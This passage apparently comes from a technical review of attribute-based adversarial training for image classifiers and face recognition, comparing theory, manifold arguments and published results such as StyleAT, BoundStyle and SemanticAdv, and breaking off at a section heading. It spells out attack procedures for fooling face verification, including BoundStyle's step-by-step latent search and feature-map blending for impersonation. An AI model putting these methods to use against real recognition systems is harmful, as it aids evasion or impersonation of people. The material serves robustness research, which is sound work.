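Joshi and colleagues proved a theorem about attackers who can change a picture in only a few directions. They assume that pictures with $d$ pixels form two round Gaussian clouds, one per class, centred at $\theta^\star$ and $-\theta^\star$ with standard deviation σ. The classifier predicts the class of a picture $x$ from the sign of the weighted sum $\langle \hat{w}, x \rangle$, where the weight vector $\hat{w}$ has length 1. The attacker can add any combination of $k$ fixed directions to the picture, one per attribute, as long as no pixel changes by more than ε. The directions are perpendicular unit vectors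 that form the columns of a matrix $U$.

Let β be the probability that such an attacker can make the classifier err on a random picture. The theorem states that

$$\beta \le \exp\left(-\frac{\left(\langle \hat{w}, \theta^\star \rangle - k\,\|U\|_{\infty,1}\,\|\hat{w}^T U\|_\infty\,\varepsilon\right)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

provided that the difference in the inner brackets isn't negative. The other symbols are:

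- $\langle \hat{w}, \theta^\star \rangle$ is the average score of a picture from the positive class, so it measures how far a typical picture is from an error.
- $\|\hat{w}^T U\|_\infty$ is the classifier's largest weight, ignoring sign, along any of the attacker's directions.
- $\|U\|_{\infty,1}$ is the furthest the attacker can move, adding up the distances along all $k$ directions, when no pixel changes by more than 1.

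Multiplied together with $k$ and ε, the last two give an upper limit on how far the attacker can lower the score.

The only weights in the theorem's bound are those along the attribute attacker's directions. If attribute training sets these weights to zero, the attacker's term disappears and the theorem bounds only ordinary errors. A pixel attacker can still lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute values of all the weights, because the theorem doesn't limit the other weights.

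Joshi and colleagues write that the bound in their theorem has $\sqrt{k}$ where an earlier bound for pixel attacks has $\sqrt{d}$, but their formula has $k$. The proof also gives $k$, because it replaces the sum of $k$ absolute weights with $k$ times the largest. To get $\sqrt{k}$, they would have had to use the length of the vector $\hat{w}^T U$ instead of its largest entry.

The proof doesn't need either factor. An earlier step already limits the attacker's total movement to $\|U\|_{\infty,1}\,\varepsilon$, and multiplying that by the largest weight gives a valid bound with no separate $k$. Suppose a classifier puts a weight of 0.1 on each of 100 pixels and the attacker may change four of them. The score can fall by at most 0.4ε, which is exactly the bound without the extra factor, whereas the published formula gives 1.6ε. The number of attributes still matters in the simpler bound, because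 $\|U\|_{\infty,1}$ grows with $k$.

### More directions, stronger attacks

An upper bound that rises with $k$ proves only that the guarantee gets weaker, not that attacks get stronger, so Joshi and colleagues also ran an experiment. They shrank one MNIST image of each digit to 10 by 10 pixels and made 500 samples by adding random noise to these ten images. They then trained a two-layer network to distinguish the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and it classified 99.6% of test samples correctly.

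They attacked it in two ways. The additive attack adds a combination of $k$ directions to the picture, as in the theorem. The multiplicative attack, which is meant to resemble a learned attribute editor, describes the picture by $k$ numbers, rescales each of them and rebuilds the picture from the result:

$$\tilde{x} = U \, \mathrm{diag}(\delta) \, U^T x$$

Accuracy fell under both attacks as $k$ grew, and the additive attack lowered it more at every $k$. Both attacks became weaker when a further step set negative pixel values to zero. Joshi and colleagues found it surprising that more non-linear attacks were weaker and left the explanation to later work. The multiplicative attack isn't a very clean model of an attribute edit, because with $k$ below 100 it discards part of the image, so in general no setting of δ recovers the original.

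### From linear classifiers to networks

Joshi and colleagues describe their theory as stylised and not directly applicable to deep networks. A linear classifier has one fixed weight for each direction, so a weight of zero on rotation would stay zero whatever noise an attacker added. A deep network's sensitivity to a change depends on the image. For example, AGAT's FashionMNIST classifier resisted rotation on clean images but hardly at all on noisy ones, which couldn't happen in such a linear classifier. Rotating an image also moves it along a curve in pixel space, while the theorem assumes straight lines.

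Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* that an attacker can fool small non-linear networks by changing a picture in directions in which the training pictures never vary. They assume that there are $\ell$ such directions out of $d$. For example, the corner pixels of handwritten digits are always black. In their setting, gradient descent changes a first-layer weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so the weights on pixels that are always zero keep their random initial values. An attacker can exploit these weights by brightening those pixels.

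With $m$ neurons, of which $r$ are active on a given picture, the network's gradient in the unused directions is very likely to have a length of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{r\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

If half the neurons are active and half the directions are unused, that comes to about 0.35, however long training lasts. Starting with smaller weights or penalizing large ones reduces the problem.

This suggests why attribute training helps so little. A rotated or enlarged digit usually still has black corners, so the edited images leave many of the same weights untrained, whereas PGD noise reaches every pixel. Applying the theorem to AGAT is an inference, and real images only roughly fit the assumption. On MNIST, 153 of 784 directions account for 95% of the variance, but the others still vary slightly.

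A large gradient also doesn't guarantee that a small change will flip the label. Melamed and colleagues prove separately that such a change exists, but only if ℓ is at least $32(m-1)\log(m^2 d)$. For a 28-by-28 digit, that limits the network to three neurons at most.

### On and off the manifold

A more general version of this idea treats natural images as a manifold, a thin curved surface within the space of all possible pixel values. A good attribute editor moves a picture along this surface to another realistic picture, for example by making a letter bolder. Pixel noise almost always moves it off the surface, giving a picture that no camera or pen would produce, such as a letter covered in faint speckle. The same is true of Robey and colleagues' surface of edited images.

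Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested this with a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly. They took the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts and shifted, slanted, scaled and rotated them with a spatial transformer. For each picture altered by a PGD attack, they searched for the nearest point on the manifold. This was almost always the original picture, so the attack had moved the picture off the manifold nearly at a right angle. They found the same result for handwritten digits, using a rougher approximation of the manifold.

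Stutz and colleagues also searched for errors on the manifold by changing the code that a generator turns into a picture. These errors were harder to find, and the changes made visual sense, such as a missing tail on an "8". The errors became rarer as the classifier learned from more data and its ordinary test error fell. The researchers conclude that robustness on the manifold is essentially generalisation, meaning accuracy on new pictures of the same kind.

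One of Stutz and colleagues' defences trains on the most damaging transformation within a range set by six parameters, which cover shift, slant, scale and rotation. This is attribute-based adversarial training, though they use a different name for it, and it improved clean accuracy more than random transformations did. But for every kind of training except pixel-based adversarial training, the success rate of pixel attacks barely changed as test error fell. An attack that succeeds almost every time could hide small gains in robustness, but on CelebA they also measured how large a change the attack needed and reached the same conclusion.

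The most direct evidence comes from training one classifier on each kind of attack, then testing each classifier on both kinds. *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (Lin, Lau et al., 2020) did this with photographs from ten broad ImageNet classes, replacing each photograph with its closest StyleGAN reproduction so that every picture lay exactly on a known manifold. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang et al., 2022) ran a similar comparison on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The last column gives accuracy when the attacker changes the generator's code.

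| Images | Trained on | Unaltered (%) | PGD (%) | Code attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | clean images | 98.82 | 3.92 | 10.74 |
| | PGD | 98.73 | 95.51 | 15.53 |
| | code attack | 98.63 | 2.11 | 96.78 |
| CIFAR-10 | clean images | 91.80 | 5.39 | 3.41 |
| | PGD | 80.72 | 50.18 | 8.51 |
| | code attack | 78.93 | 3.21 | 26.66 |
| ImageNet classes | clean images | 74.72 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| | PGD | 73.31 | 38.88 | 7.23 |
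| | code attack | 78.10 | 0.25 | 27.53 |

Training on code attacks gave no useful protection against PGD on any of the three datasets, and on two of them accuracy under PGD fell slightly. PGD training did a little better in the other direction, adding 5 to 7 points against code attacks. (Xiao and colleagues also list ImageNet results, but nearly all of those match Lin and colleagues' figures to the last digit, so they don't count as a separate test.)

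An attack on the generator's latent code can change anything the generator represents, not only named attributes such as hair colour. Attribute training covers only some of these changes, so the classifier remains vulnerable to other changes on the manifold, as well as to changes off it.

### Objections to the manifold account

Xiao and colleagues object that leaving the manifold can't be the main reason classifiers fail, because attacks that stay on it succeed more often. The table only partly supports this, since on MNIST the plain classifier did worse under PGD. The comparison is also uneven, because code attacks can change the pixels much more than PGD can.

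Xiao and colleagues therefore also ran a test with equal limits on the size of the change. They ranked the 3,072 directions in CIFAR-10's pixel space by how much the training pictures vary along them, and treated the top directions as an approximation of the manifold. A plain classifier's accuracy was 12% when the attacker could use only the top 500 directions, and 22% when the attacker could use only the bottom 500. They report the same pattern for an adversarially trained classifier, but the figures in their text show the opposite, with higher accuracy for the top 1,000 directions (66.43%) than for the bottom 1,000 (58.74%).

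*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) seems to conflict with the result for plain classifiers. In its experiments, a PGD attack restricted to directions off the manifold needed a much smaller change than one that had to stay on it. The two findings may be compatible, because Xiao and colleagues gave both attackers the same number of directions, while far more directions lead off the manifold than along it. Each off-manifold direction may matter less to the classifier, but an attacker who can use all of them at once may still need only a small change.

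Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, note that removing unused directions from the data doesn't make classifiers robust in practice, so those directions can't fully explain the weakness. They attribute it to slow learning in directions where the data vary only slightly. Gradient descent has to take steps small enough for the directions with the most variation, and those steps are too small to learn quickly in the others.

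One example is a classifier that separates birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most of the animals, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird, so the classifier also needs to learn about beaks. Before it has learned enough about beaks, it can label every training example correctly and still have a decision boundary very close to some of the examples. In an experiment with artificial data, accuracy had reached 100% after 100 rounds of training, but the boundary kept moving away from the data long afterwards. Longer training, and optimisers that adjust for differences in how much features vary, made classifiers much more robust without training on adversarial examples.

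If Haldar and colleagues are right, ordinary training would eventually constrain the model along some of the directions outside the attributes. Attribute edits wouldn't speed this up, because they mostly add variation in directions that already have plenty. They could even slow learning in the other directions, though Haldar and colleagues didn't test that.

*A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that dividing changes into those along the manifold and those off it also misses attacks that combine the two. In the paper's counterexample, the manifold is a line of length 1 and every point on it has the same correct label. The classifier's decision boundary runs high above the line but dips close to it in $n$ narrow slots, each $1/n^2$ wide. Moving along the line never causes an error. Moving straight up causes one only from inside a slot, and the slots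 cover $1/n$ of the line. But an attacker who moves diagonally can reach a slot from anywhere on the line. With 100 slots and ε = 0.1, moving straight up succeeds from 1% of points, while moving diagonally succeeds from all of them.

A classifier could therefore do well against attribute edits alone and noise alone, but still fail against the two together. However, Zhang and colleagues also prove that, for small ε, if a classifier resists every change at right angles to the manifold and changes along it of up to 2ε, then it resists all changes of up to ε, apart from its ordinary errors.

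### Pixel training against attribute changes

The linear example also covers the reverse case, in which a classifier trains against pixel changes of size ε. Each unit of weight on a feature adds the feature's value to the score but lets the attacker subtract ε. At ε = 0.2, the weak pixel features, with a value of 0.1, add less than the attacker can subtract, so training removes them. The attribute $a$ is still worth using because its value, 0.5, is greater than ε.

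If the weights on $s$ and $a$ stay at 1 and 2, the score is now 2 and the sum of the weights is 3, so the label flips only at a pixel change of 2/3, almost three times as much as before. But pixel training has made the attribute attack easier, because the attacker now has to lower $a$ by only 1, compared with 1.5 for the original classifier.

Engstrom and colleagues found something similar when they tested PGD-trained classifiers on the same range of rotations and shifts as their other classifiers. The last three columns give accuracy under the worst edit found in a search over a fixed grid.

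| Images | Training | Unaltered (%) | Worst shift (%) | Worst rotation (%) | Worst combination (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | standard | 99.31 | 89.80 | 70.98 | 26.02 |
| | PGD | 98.65 | 34.13 | 72.03 | 1.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | standard | 92.62 | 66.17 | 24.71 | 2.80 |
| | PGD | 80.21 | 59.02 | 20.98 | 6.02 |

One paper calls robustness to pixel changes and robustness to rotations and shifts largely orthogonal, meaning that neither brings the other. That describes CIFAR-10 fairly well, but on MNIST, pixel training made the model clearly less robust to rotations and shifts, and nearly all of the harm came from shifts. When PGD noise was combined with rotations and shifts, the total loss in accuracy was roughly the sum of the separate losses.

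In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) tested both directions with a wider range of changes. They trained networks to sort ImageNet photographs into birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish. They trained one network on ten common changes, including rotation, shifts, colour, contrast, blur and random noise, and others on pixel attacks. Their robustness score is accuracy after the change divided by accuracy before it, so a score of 1 means no loss of accuracy.

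Training on the ten common changes raised the average score on those changes from 0.85 to 0.97, but raised the score against white-box PGD only from 0.00 to 0.01. The training included random noise, which gave almost no protection against noise designed to fool the classifier.

In the other direction, the PGD-trained network averaged 0.85 on the common changes, the same as the standard one. Laugros and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of robustness are independent, but the average hides gains and losses that cancel out:

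| Change | Standard | PGD-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Contrast | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Colour | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Shift | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Rotation | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Flip | 0.78 | 0.79 |

PGD training helped with noise and blur but hurt with most changes that resemble attribute edits. Over the last six rows, the average score fell from 0.86 to 0.80. The changes were random, and an attacker choosing the worst one would probably have lowered the score further.

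Training against pixel attacks also worked badly against an attack that edits attributes to cause errors. In *SemanticAdv* (2019), a PGD-trained network was 46.7% accurate under PGD but only 10% accurate under edits to facial attributes.

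## Does it hold against stronger attribute edits?

Training on attribute edits still helps when the attacker searches a richer set of edits, but the trained models make many errors. The most detailed evidence comes from face recognition. Under the strongest StyleGAN edits, training raised one network's accuracy from 40% to 51% on one dataset, but by less than one percentage point, to 35%, on another. Edits of that strength stop most human viewers from recognising the person, so it isn't always clear that the network is wrong.

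### Blending inside the editor

Joshi and colleagues gave their attacker between one and six attribute sliders. *SemanticAdv* also let the attacker adjust the internal values of the image editor, StarGAN, which takes a photograph and a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as pale skin or blond hair. The paper's main target is face verification, where the attacker edits a photograph of one person until the network matches it to a specific other person.

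The simpler version of the attack blends attribute lists. Let $c$ be the photograph's own attributes and $c^{new}$ the same list with one attribute switched. The attacker chooses a number α between 0 and 1 and computes

$$c^* = \alpha\, c + (1-\alpha)\, c^{new}, \qquad x^* = G(x, c^*)$$

This amounts to a single slider. If the switched attribute is blond hair, α = 0.5 asks for hair halfway to blond.

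The stronger version splits the editor $G$ into an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the photograph and its attributes into a feature map, which is a grid of internal values, and the decoder turns the feature map into a picture. The attacker computes one feature map for the old attributes and one for the new, then blends them entry by entry:

$$f^* = B \odot G_{enc}(x, c) + (1-B) \odot G_{enc}(x, c^{new}), \qquad x^* = G_{dec}(f^*)$$

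The symbol ⊙ means multiplication of matching entries, and $B$ holds a separate weight between 0 and 1 for every entry. The attacker can therefore apply the change fully in one part of the face, partly in another and not at all in a third. A penalty on differences between neighbouring weights keeps the blend smooth.

Blending attributes succeeded 0.08% of the time against a ResNet-101 verification network, while blending feature maps succeeded 99.4% to 100% of the time, depending on the layer. With a stricter threshold for a match, the rates were 0% for attributes and 59.5% to 99.5% for feature maps. Switching an attribute without any search almost never produced the match the attacker wanted, even with 17 attributes to try, so the success comes from the search over $B$.

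The 0.08% figure makes ordinary attribute attacks look weaker than they are. The attacker in that test could change only one attribute, had to keep it within its normal range, and had to impersonate a particular person. Joshi and colleagues' attacker could exaggerate several attributes at once and only had to flip a binary classifier's answer.

With so many weights, the attacker may no longer be editing only attributes. In the street-scene version of the attack, the feature map has 1,024 channels on a 16-by-16 grid, or 262,144 values, while the picture has only 196,608. An attacker with that much freedom could in principle produce something close to pixel noise. The evidence in *SemanticAdv* suggests that the attack doesn't rely on noise alone, because the changes cluster around the edited feature, and JPEG compression and blurring stopped fewer of these attacks than of CW attacks.

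The attack also worked on Face++, a commercial service whose network the attacker couldn't inspect. Images built to fool ResNet-101 also fooled Face++ 67.7% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the CW attack.

### The defences that SemanticAdv tested

The 10% accuracy of the PGD-trained network comes from a very small experiment. The network had to tell ten people apart, so guessing would score 10%. It scored 86.7% on unaltered photographs and 46.7% under PGD, while an ordinary network scored 93.3% on unaltered photographs and 0% under the feature-map attack. All of these accuracies are multiples of 1/30, after rounding, so the test set probably held only about 30 photographs. The gap between 46.7% and 10% would then be 11 photographs.

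*SemanticAdv* reports in its abstract that "attribute-based" defences fail, but it is referring to AMI, which is a detector. The paper didn't test a classifier trained on attribute edits. AMI uses parts of the network that respond to facial attributes to flag photographs that someone may have tampered with. At a setting where it wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary photographs, it flagged 8% of the attacked ones, so it did no better than flagging photographs at random.

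### An editor that reverses exactly

*Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization* (Yüksel, Stich and colleagues, 2021) trains classifiers on a richer kind of edit. Its editor is a normalizing flow, a network whose steps can all be reversed. It converts a photograph into a code and the code back into exactly the same photograph, so it avoids the reconstruction errors of editors such as AttGAN and StarGAN. The code has as many values as the photograph has pixel values, and none of them corresponds to a named attribute.

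One CIFAR-10 classifier trained on random changes to the code. Another trained on changes found with three gradient steps that raised the classifier's loss, within a limit on how far the code could move. These two classifiers, along with an ordinary one and a PGD-trained one, were then tested against both kinds of change.

| Training | Accuracy under random code changes (%) | Accuracy under optimised code changes (%) |
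|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.5 | 58.8 |
| PGD | 76.9 | 36.2 |
| Random code changes | 94.1 | 71.2 |
| Optimised code changes | 94.6 | 76.4 |

The classifier in the last row was 96.6% accurate on unaltered photographs. Random changes lowered its accuracy by about 2 points and optimised ones by about 20. It was still 17.6 points more accurate than the standard classifier, but training on random changes, which requires no search, gave 12.4 of those points. The PGD-trained classifier did far worse than the standard one against both kinds of change.

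The 76.4% is probably too high, because the test used the same three-step search the classifier had trained against. A longer search might find more errors. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on a generator's codes scored only 26.7% under a code attack, though the generator and limits were different.

The evidence that these edits preserve the label is indirect. On average, an optimised edit changed at least one pixel by 0.44, compared with 0.03 for PGD. Yet the edited pictures were statistically much closer to real CIFAR-10 photographs than PGD's. This suggests that the edited pictures look realistic, but a realistic picture can still show a different object from the original.

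### BoundStyle, an attack fast enough for training

StyleAT, the defence proposed by Shapira and colleagues, is the fullest test of attribute training against strong edits. It protects face verification networks. Its training uses BoundStyle, an attack that edits faces through StyleGAN3, a later version of the StyleGAN face generator. The attacker has two photographs of the same person and tries to make the network decide that they show different people:

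1. Find a code $l$ from which StyleGAN3 reproduces the first photograph, using an encoder and then 150 gradient steps.
2. Adjust the generator's weights slightly so that it reproduces this face more accurately and remains easy to edit.
3. Start with a small random change δ to the code.
4. Generate the face from $l + \delta$, and measure how similar the recognition network finds it to the second photograph.
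5. Move δ in the direction that lowers the similarity. If δ is now longer than the budget $b$, shrink it to length $b$. Repeat steps 4 and 5 up to 30 times.

In symbols, the attacker minimises

$$L_{atk} = \mathrm{sim}\big(F(C(G(l+\delta))),\, F(C(x_e))\big) \quad \text{with} \quad \|\delta\|_2 \le b$$

where $G$ is the generator, $C$ crops and aligns the face, $F$ extracts the features the network compares, and $x_e$ is the second photograph. The attacker doesn't choose attributes by name. When Shapira and colleagues looked for the main directions in which BoundStyle had moved the codes, however, they found recognisable ones, including ageing, smoother skin, lighting, head pose and the width of the face.

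An attacker could search an even larger space. The attack in *Assessing Neural Network Robustness via Adversarial Pivotal Tuning* (2022) changes both the generator's weights and the code to fool the classifier, while BoundStyle keeps the weights fixed after step 2.

BoundStyle takes about 8 seconds per image. DiffPrivate, the diffusion-based attack that Shapira and colleagues used for comparison, takes 79 seconds, which is too slow to attack tens of thousands of training photographs repeatedly.

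### How StyleAT trains a network

StyleAT starts from an already trained recognition network and fine-tunes it with three losses. Each is a triplet loss, which compares a photograph $a$ with another photograph $p$ of the same person and a photograph $n$ of someone else:

$$\max\big(0,\; \mathrm{sim}(n,a) - \mathrm{sim}(p,a) + \mu\big)$$

The loss is zero once $a$ is more similar to $p$ than to $n$ by at least the margin μ. For $n$, the training picks the stranger in the current batch whom the network finds most similar to $a$. The three losses differ in what happens to $a$:

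- **Clean loss:** $a$ is an unaltered photograph, which preserves ordinary accuracy.
- **Edit loss:** BoundStyle edits $a$.
- **Pixel loss:** BoundStyle edits $a$, and then two steps of PGD add noise of up to 24/255, three times the common limit.

For ResNet, the weights on the three losses are 0.35, 0.45 and 0.2. For the second network, RepVGG, they are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1.

During training, BoundStyle takes three steps instead of 30, which makes the attack weaker. At the largest budget, 30 steps lowered an undefended ResNet's accuracy on LFW, one of the two test datasets, from 99.1% to 39.5%. Three steps lowered it to 51.2%, which is about 80% of the drop that 30 steps caused.

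The training set has 52,269 pairs of photographs from MS-Celeb-1M, a large collection of celebrity faces. Finding their codes and adjusting the generator took about nine GPU-days, but a developer has to do this only once. Fine-tuning each network then took about four days on eight GPUs, and Shapira and colleagues needed several runs to choose the settings.

### What the training gained

Shapira and colleagues tested the networks on two datasets they hadn't used for training, with 216 same-person pairs from LFW (Labeled Faces in the Wild) and 156 from VGG-Face. They set the match threshold so that the network wrongly matched 1% of different-person pairs. The table shows the share of same-person pairs the network still matched after a white-box attacker edited one photograph in each pair. DiffPrivate, which StyleAT never trained on, has its own budget scale of 1 to 6.

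| Test pairs and network | Training | BoundStyle, budget 1 (%) | BoundStyle, budget 2 (%) | BoundStyle, budget 3 (%) | DiffPrivate, budget 4 (%) | DiffPrivate, budget 6 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW, ResNet | Standard | 93.5 | 70.8 | 39.5 | 71.8 | 33.8 |
| | StyleAT | 97.7 | 84.3 | 50.7 | 86.6 | 47.2 |
| LFW, RepVGG | Standard | 92.6 | 69.4 | 40.5 | 72.7 | 38.0 |
| | StyleAT | 97.2 | 84.7 | 54.3 | 92.6 | 50.0 |
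| VGG-Face, ResNet | Standard | 84.0 | 59.6 | 34.6 | 30.3 | 17.4 |
| | StyleAT | 88.5 | 65.4 | 35.3 | 41.9 | 18.1 |
| VGG-Face, RepVGG | Standard | 80.8 | 60.3 | 32.0 | 32.3 | 17.4 |
| | StyleAT | 89.1 | 69.9 | 35.7 | 43.2 | 20.6 |

The defence works on LFW. It removed about half the errors at BoundStyle's middle budget, and at the largest budget it raised accuracy by 11 points for ResNet and 14 for RepVGG. Accuracy on unaltered photographs stayed above 99%.

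The results on VGG-Face are much weaker. ResNet gained 0.7 points, or about one pair of photographs, at the largest budget of each attack. The 95% confidence intervals for the defended and undefended networks overlap at every budget, but that doesn't prove the defence had no effect. Both networks were tested on the same pairs, so comparing them pair by pair would be more sensitive, and StyleAT came out ahead at every budget. But even at BoundStyle's middle budget, it removed only 14% of ResNet's errors.

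It is unclear why the two datasets differ so much. The threshold may be part of the reason, because Shapira and colleagues set it using LFW photographs. The editor may also damage VGG-Face photographs more. With DiffPrivate's smallest budget, an undefended ResNet lost nothing on LFW but 23 points on VGG-Face, which seems too large a drop for such a small search to cause.

Shapira and colleagues report headline gains of up to 28.6 points against BoundStyle and 46.3 against DiffPrivate in their introduction, but 33.3 and 50.9 in their results section. All four figures exceed the largest gain in the full white-box results, 20.9 points, evidently because they come from tests with a weaker attacker.

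### When the attacker doesn't know about the defence

In those tests, a grey-box attacker builds the edits against the undefended network and submits them to the defended one. With RepVGG on LFW at DiffPrivate's largest budget, the defended network matched 88.9% of pairs against this attacker and 50.0% against a white-box attacker. The undefended network matched 38.0%.

The grey-box figure is partly due to how poorly DiffPrivate's edits carry over from one network to another, even when neither has a defence. An undefended SwinT network matched 49% of LFW pairs when DiffPrivate attacked it directly, but between 90% and 97% when the attacker had built the edits against a convolutional network such as ResNet. Across all seven undefended networks in the study, edits built against one network fooled another only 43% as often as they fooled the original on LFW. At the largest budget, this implies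 an accuracy of roughly 70% without any defence.

StyleAT's 88.9% is higher than that, even though the defended RepVGG is a fine-tuned copy of the network under attack, and edits should transfer to it more easily than to an unrelated network. The training probably explains some of the difference. Shapira and colleagues could measure how much by fine-tuning the same network for equally long on unaltered photographs and running the same test.

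BoundStyle's edits carry over much better, retaining 76% of their original success rate on LFW and 86% on VGG-Face. Keeping the defence secret therefore protects less against them.

### The noise inside DiffPrivate's edits

Much of the gain against DiffPrivate seems to be protection against pixel noise, which makes it weaker evidence that training on one kind of face edit protects against another. Filters that remove fine noise weaken DiffPrivate far more than BoundStyle, and Shapira and colleagues found several other signs of hidden noise.

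They subtracted each original photograph from its edited version and split the difference into coarse and fine patterns. More than 90% of BoundStyle's change lay within a frequency radius of about 15. Low frequencies correspond to broad changes such as lighting or face shape. DiffPrivate needed a radius of about 30 for the same share, so its changes contain more fine detail. The extra detail isn't conclusive on its own, since wrinkles and strands of hair are also fine detail.

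Stronger evidence comes from DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. DiffPure raised accuracy by up to 36.6 points against DiffPrivate but lowered it by up to 6 points against BoundStyle. Cleaning up the image should have helped much less against DiffPrivate if that attack had worked only by changing the visible face.

StyleAT's pixel loss was also responsible for much of the gain, and not only at DiffPrivate's largest budget. The table gives ResNet's results on LFW with and without it:

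| DiffPrivate budget | Standard (%) | StyleAT without the pixel loss (%) | Full StyleAT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 71.8 | 79.6 | 86.6 |
| 5 | 41.7 | 46.3 | 54.2 |
| 6 | 33.8 | 38.0 | 47.2 |

The pixel loss supplied about half of the total gain at budget 4 and about two-thirds at budgets 5 and 6. The rest of the gain at budget 6 is 4.2 points, or nine pairs out of 216, which could easily be chance.

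Results for DOA, a defence that trains the network on faces partly covered by small adversarial patches, without attribute edits, support the same conclusion. On LFW, its results against DiffPrivate were statistically indistinguishable from StyleAT's. Against BoundStyle at the largest budget, both networks did worse with DOA than with no defence, and RepVGG fell from 40.5% to 34.5%. The clearest evidence that training on edits helps StyleAT resist them therefore comes from BoundStyle, the attack it trained on.

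### Does the edited face still show the same person?

All of these accuracies depend on "same person" still being the correct answer after the edit. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke et al., 2025), a framework for testing such attacks on human viewers, separates two requirements that papers often conflate. First, the edit must preserve the label, meaning that people's most common answer is the same before and after it. Second, people must rate the edited image as hardly more tampered-with than the original. In a study with 346 participants, three colour-changing attacks and three diffusion-based attacks all failed the second requirement.

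An attribute attack doesn't necessarily need to be hard to notice. Added glasses are easy to see, but the face still belongs to the same person. If the edit makes the face look like a different person, however, the classifier may not have made an error.

The human study in *SemanticAdv* doesn't test the first requirement. It asked people whether an original photograph or an attacked one looked more reasonable, but a face can look reasonable and still belong to someone else. At the strictest setting, people chose the attacked photograph 39% of the time, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the difference.

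Shapira and colleagues did ask 181 people whether the two photographs in each pair showed the same person. The table compares the answers for same-person pairs with ResNet's results on LFW. The comparison is only approximate because the human study also used VGG-Face photographs.

| Attack and budget | People (%) | Standard ResNet (%) | StyleAT ResNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoundStyle, 1 | 64.8 | 93.5 | 97.7 |
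| BoundStyle, 1.5 | 57.3 | 83.8 | 91.7 |
| BoundStyle, 2 | 48.2 | 70.8 | 84.3 |
| BoundStyle, 3 | 33.2 | 39.5 | 50.7 |
| DiffPrivate, 2 | 69.8 | 98.6 | 99.5 |
| DiffPrivate, 4 | 54.9 | 71.8 | 86.6 |
| DiffPrivate, 6 | 47.0 | 33.8 | 47.2 |

People were right about 85% of the time on unedited photographs, since matching strangers' faces is hard. Even edits at BoundStyle's smallest budget lowered their accuracy by 20 points. At the largest budget, they answered "different people" two-thirds of the time, so by the majority rule in *SCOOTER* a typical edit at that budget doesn't preserve the label. Shapira and colleagues chose their maximum budgets to help preserve identity, but they acknowledge that human accuracy drops substantially at those budgets and describe them as stress tests.

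StyleAT's failure to improve on VGG-Face at BoundStyle's largest budget is less damaging than it appears, because the network's answers mostly matched those of the human viewers. The smaller budgets are a fairer test, and the defence gained between 4 and 15 points on them across both datasets and networks.

The human results also support the idea that DiffPrivate hides noise in its pictures, because at its largest budget they misled the networks more than they misled people. The seven undefended networks averaged about 36% on LFW and 16% on VGG-Face, well below the human 47%. At BoundStyle's largest budget, the same networks did slightly better than people on average.

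The identity problem affects the training as well. StyleAT trains with BoundStyle's largest budget, and each search step is at least as long as that budget, so most training edits probably end up at the limit. Training uses three steps, which may hide identity less than the 30 used in testing, but the network is still likely to learn from many faces that people would no longer recognize as the same person. This could make it match strangers too often. Fixing the rate of false matches at 1% controls this for unaltered photographs. Shapira and colleagues didn't test whether an attacker could edit one person's face to pass as another's, which is the attack in *SemanticAdv*.

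### Attacks guided by text

Newer attacks can create images without a photograph to edit. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes InSUR, which starts from a written instruction such as "Realistic image of boat, specifically, canoe". A diffusion model then produces a picture that should fit the instruction but fool a classifier.

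A diffusion model builds its picture over many denoising steps, and the early, noisy versions contain little that a classifier can use. InSUR therefore takes up to four large steps ahead to get a rough preview of the finished picture. It computes a surrogate classifier's loss on the preview, adjusts the current noisy picture to raise that loss, and then takes the next ordinary step. The surrogate stands in for the target classifier, so the attacker doesn't need access to the target.

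To check the attacked picture's meaning, InSUR also generates a nearly identical twin without the attack. Hu and colleagues count a success only if the target classifier labels the twin correctly and the attacked picture incorrectly. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the attack succeeded on 62.0% of the pictures with correctly labelled twins, averaged over six standard ImageNet classifiers. Some successes may be trivial, such as mistaking one species of shark for another. When the wrong answer had to fall outside a broader category, such as "boat", the rate was 47.9%. The twin makes it more likely that the attacked picture still fits the instruction, but people would still need to check.

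There are no known published tests of an attribute-trained model against InSUR, and there seem to be none against the other recent diffusion-based attacks. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of the field, describes one such attack that optimises several attributes at once inside a diffusion model, which makes it a natural next test for attribute training. The survey also reports success rates near 100% for another attack against leading classifiers on RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models. Those classifiers were mostly trained against pixel attacks, so the result is weak evidence of how an attribute-trained model would do.

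## Does it ever protect against attacks it was not trained on?

Training on image edits has sometimes made classifiers more resistant to several kinds of attack not used in training, though mostly ones that change images in a similar way to those edits. The most favourable result is in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues, 2021). Its classifier kept between 29% and 52% accuracy under four attacks it was not trained on, including PGD, against which AGAT gave very little protection.

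### How Generative Adversarial Training works

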